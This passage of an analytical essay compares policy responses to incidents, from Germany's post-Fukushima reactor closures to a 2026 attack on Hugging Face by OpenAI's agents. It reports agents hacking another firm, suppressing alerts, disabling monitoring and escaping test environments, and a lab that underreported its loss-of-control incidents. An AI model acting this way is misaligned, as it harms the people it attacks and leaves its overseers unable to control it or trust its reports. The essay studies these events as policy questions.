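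The meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011 led Germany to make a far more expensive decision. Only a few months earlier, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. Within days of the accident, the government ordered the seven oldest to shut down, and an eighth that was already offline never restarted. That summer, parliament voted by a large majority to close the rest by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis.

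In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of closing the reactors. They used hourly records from power plants to model what would have happened if the reactors had kept running, and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. Their 2019 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from air pollution that caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The version published in 2022 lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, with deaths from air pollution still the largest part.

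By a rough calculation, the closures would have justified those costs only if the chance of an accident at the highest level of severity had been between 7 and 18 times the historical rate. The world's reactors had two such accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 14,500 reactor-years. At that rate, the eight reactors closed in 2011 would have had about a 0.11% chance of one each year. If an accident would cost Germany €400 billion, roughly twice the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima, closing them avoided an expected loss of about €0.44 billion a year.

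Supporters of the decision can point to the commission on energy ethics that Merkel appointed. It concluded that Fukushima had changed how people saw the risk more than the risk itself, because an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan made it harder to believe that engineers had thought of everything. The commission also argued that Germany had safer ways to produce electricity. Some supporters reject any calculation that multiplies a small probability by the loss of a whole region.

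The best defence of Germany's 2011 vote is that it mostly restored an earlier plan. A law from 2002 had already set the country on course to close its reactors by the early 2020s, and the government had dropped that plan in autumn 2010. The political agreement may also have helped renewable energy, which grew from 17% of Germany's electricity consumption in 2010 to more than half in 2023.

Even so, none of this explains why Germany closed working reactors before coal plants. The commission's argument about unforeseen failures is a reason to raise the estimated risk of nuclear power, perhaps several-fold, but coal plants were killing people every year in normal operation. On the evidence available now, shutting the eight reactors so quickly was an over-reaction, although the larger decision to give up nuclear power was only partly a reaction to Fukushima.

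### OpenAI's training pause

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI responded sooner than any government. It immediately barred its most advanced models from any task in its research clusters that let them run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack and, separately, to preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework.

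Sam Altman said that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published on 30 July. His statement came before OpenAI decided, on 7 August, that Astra might be at the critical level, so the first measures were a reaction to the attack. The later ones were more a response to Astra's test results, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company denied it was simply reacting to the breach. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first time a leading lab has publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking skills.

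The visible delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The lasting burden is monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. Before the attack, OpenAI monitored the training runs and internal uses it thought riskiest, but not everything that gave models access to tools. This gap was a failure of preparation, and it would have been worth fixing even if the attack had shown nothing new about what the models could do.

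Later evidence suggests that the response was, if anything, too small. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If that happened after the new system was in place, the system had serious gaps.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

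A week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the automation of AI research, in case the world needs them, but it does not ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) connects the letter to alarm over the attack and to worry about AI systems that design their successors.

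The letter mentions only the second. Its full text, reprinted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, doesn't mention Hugging Face or hacking. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* traces the request to June, when Anthropic called for a verifiable way to pause, and describes the attack as the moment the worry became concrete.

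The signatories' comments support the longer history. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces all 70 comments that were public on the day the letter appeared. Only one mentions the attack, which Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called "a clear and undeniable warning sign". Most of the others are about the speed of progress, competition between companies or the automation of research. But only about 6% of the signatories had commented by then, so the attack may have persuaded others to sign without their saying so.

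Before the attack, thezvi already supported preparing ways to slow AI development. Afterwards he also thought that OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its models' behaviour. It was sensible to change only his view of OpenAI, because the attack was much better evidence about that company's models than about how soon AI will automate research.

Several signatories gave a reason for acting before the next event. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that slowing AI down could do more harm than good, but that if a slowdown happens, careful planning would be better than a sudden reaction to a crisis. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws went further in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), asking the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI development.

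Other groups instead used the same attack to argue for open security tools, including models that anyone can download. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote them. Platformer reports that the alliance grew out of frustration that Hugging Face had been unable to use the leading American models to investigate the break-in. The Trump administration had made limits on those models' hacking abilities a condition of their release. This precaution against AI hacking thus made it harder for a victim of AI hacking to respond, a drawback that officials should consider when they judge such limits.

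Both groups had their policies ready, as Birkland would have predicted. Some members of the public saw no need for any policy. Readers told Platformer's Casey Newton that the attack was a marketing stunt, or that it meant nothing because AI has no intentions. A stunt is unlikely, since OpenAI had to halt valuable work and now faces a lawsuit. Whether AI has intentions is irrelevant to a company whose servers have been broken into.

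### The US–China incident channel

In late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared it to the Cold War hotline. Neither that article nor ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) mentions the attack on Hugging Face.

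The US and Chinese presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI at their summit in May, before the attack. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (aisafetychina) collected Chinese experts' proposals from that week. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested ways to communicate about AI incidents and warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. An essay from a leading Chinese foreign policy institute cited Claude Mythos Preview as evidence of how fast AI was advancing. On 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that a first meeting was already planned for September.

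The attack may still have strengthened the case for a channel. Tracing the intrusion to OpenAI's agents took days. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, officials in Beijing could have spent those days suspecting the US government. A channel costs very little, so even a small reduction in the risk of such a misunderstanding would justify it. But it will help only if both sides know when to use it, and Berkowitz writes that nobody has made clear which incidents would qualify.

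### Bills in Congress

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would require large AI developers to undergo independent audits and publish reports on their safety practices. Such a bill takes far longer than two days to write. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the bill was the central part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released seven weeks before. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* also describes it as the text for one part of that draft.

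In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. At that point, policy researchers were asking for urgent action based on tests alone. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, used AISI's results in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* to argue for government testing of AI models, more money for fixing software flaws and an office to collect statistics on cyberattacks.

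The administration had also acted before the attack. Nolan recounts that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials judged its abilities similar. A single event may have mattered even then, because the Washington Examiner attributes the pressure on Anthropic to a hacking incident linked to China.

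The attack gave supporters of the FRONTIER Act a new argument. In a press release collected by Capitol Releases, Caleb Knapp of the advocacy group Secure AI Now mentions it as one of several recent cases of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. But the bill would probably have appeared that summer anyway, and Congress had not passed it by early December.

### California's lawsuit

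California's response is the most clearly tied to the attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November in a complaint that centres on Hugging Face, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its way of developing models is a public nuisance. In a statement that Boone quotes, OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

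The fines could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if the court counted each of about 80 incidents as one violation by both. The court could also count violations in other ways. The state's more important demands are for any profits from the alleged violations and for a court order forcing OpenAI to change its practices.

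*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This is a claim about what OpenAI knew in advance, and the stronger the evidence for it, the less the attack should have changed a well-informed forecast. To avoid judging by hindsight, a court would have to rely on warnings from before July. Axios reports that OpenAI's teams had seen agents breaking out of their test environments as early as May.

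The investigation has also given forecasters new information. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, they should raise estimates of how often such incidents happen, though they don't show how serious the undisclosed ones were.

### Comparing the responses

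| Event | What people believed before | What it revealed | Response | How the response looks now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Users could trust one another | No way to coordinate a defence | A small emergency team | Cheap and useful |
| Stuxnet | Software might destroy machinery | It could, with great effort | Warnings of a new kind of war | Premature about small groups |
| SolarWinds | Updates from suppliers were safe | One supplier could expose many agencies | An executive order | Reasonable, unevenly carried out |
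| Davis-Besse | Operators would understand a leak | They could misread it | A memo that led to nothing | A costly failure to act |
| Fukushima | A rich country could prevent a meltdown | Known flood risks could go ignored | Germany closed eight reactors at once | Too costly for the risk removed |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Agents could hack, but few expected hundreds to organise | Weak isolation and monitoring | OpenAI's pause, a lawsuit and support for existing plans | Too early to judge, but monitoring still seems weak |

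The responses that look best in hindsight targeted the specific weakness that the event exposed. CERT gave administrators a way to warn one another, and Dunn's proposed instructions would have told operators when they could safely reduce the emergency cooling water. Fukushima exposed a Japanese operator's neglect of known flood risks, so a similarly targeted response in Germany would have meant checking German plants for neglected risks. Germany's reactor safety commission did check that spring, and found the plants better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima had been.

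It also matters how easily a government or company can reverse its response. Germany could not cheaply restart a reactor once workers had begun to dismantle it, whereas OpenAI could resume training after two weeks. When an event is hard to interpret, a temporary measure gives officials time to investigate before they commit to a permanent one, but they may stop paying attention once the measure ends. OpenAI's largest training run was still on hold when the company published its August statement. Its decision about when to restart that run, and on what evidence, will be a better test of what it learned than the two-week pause.
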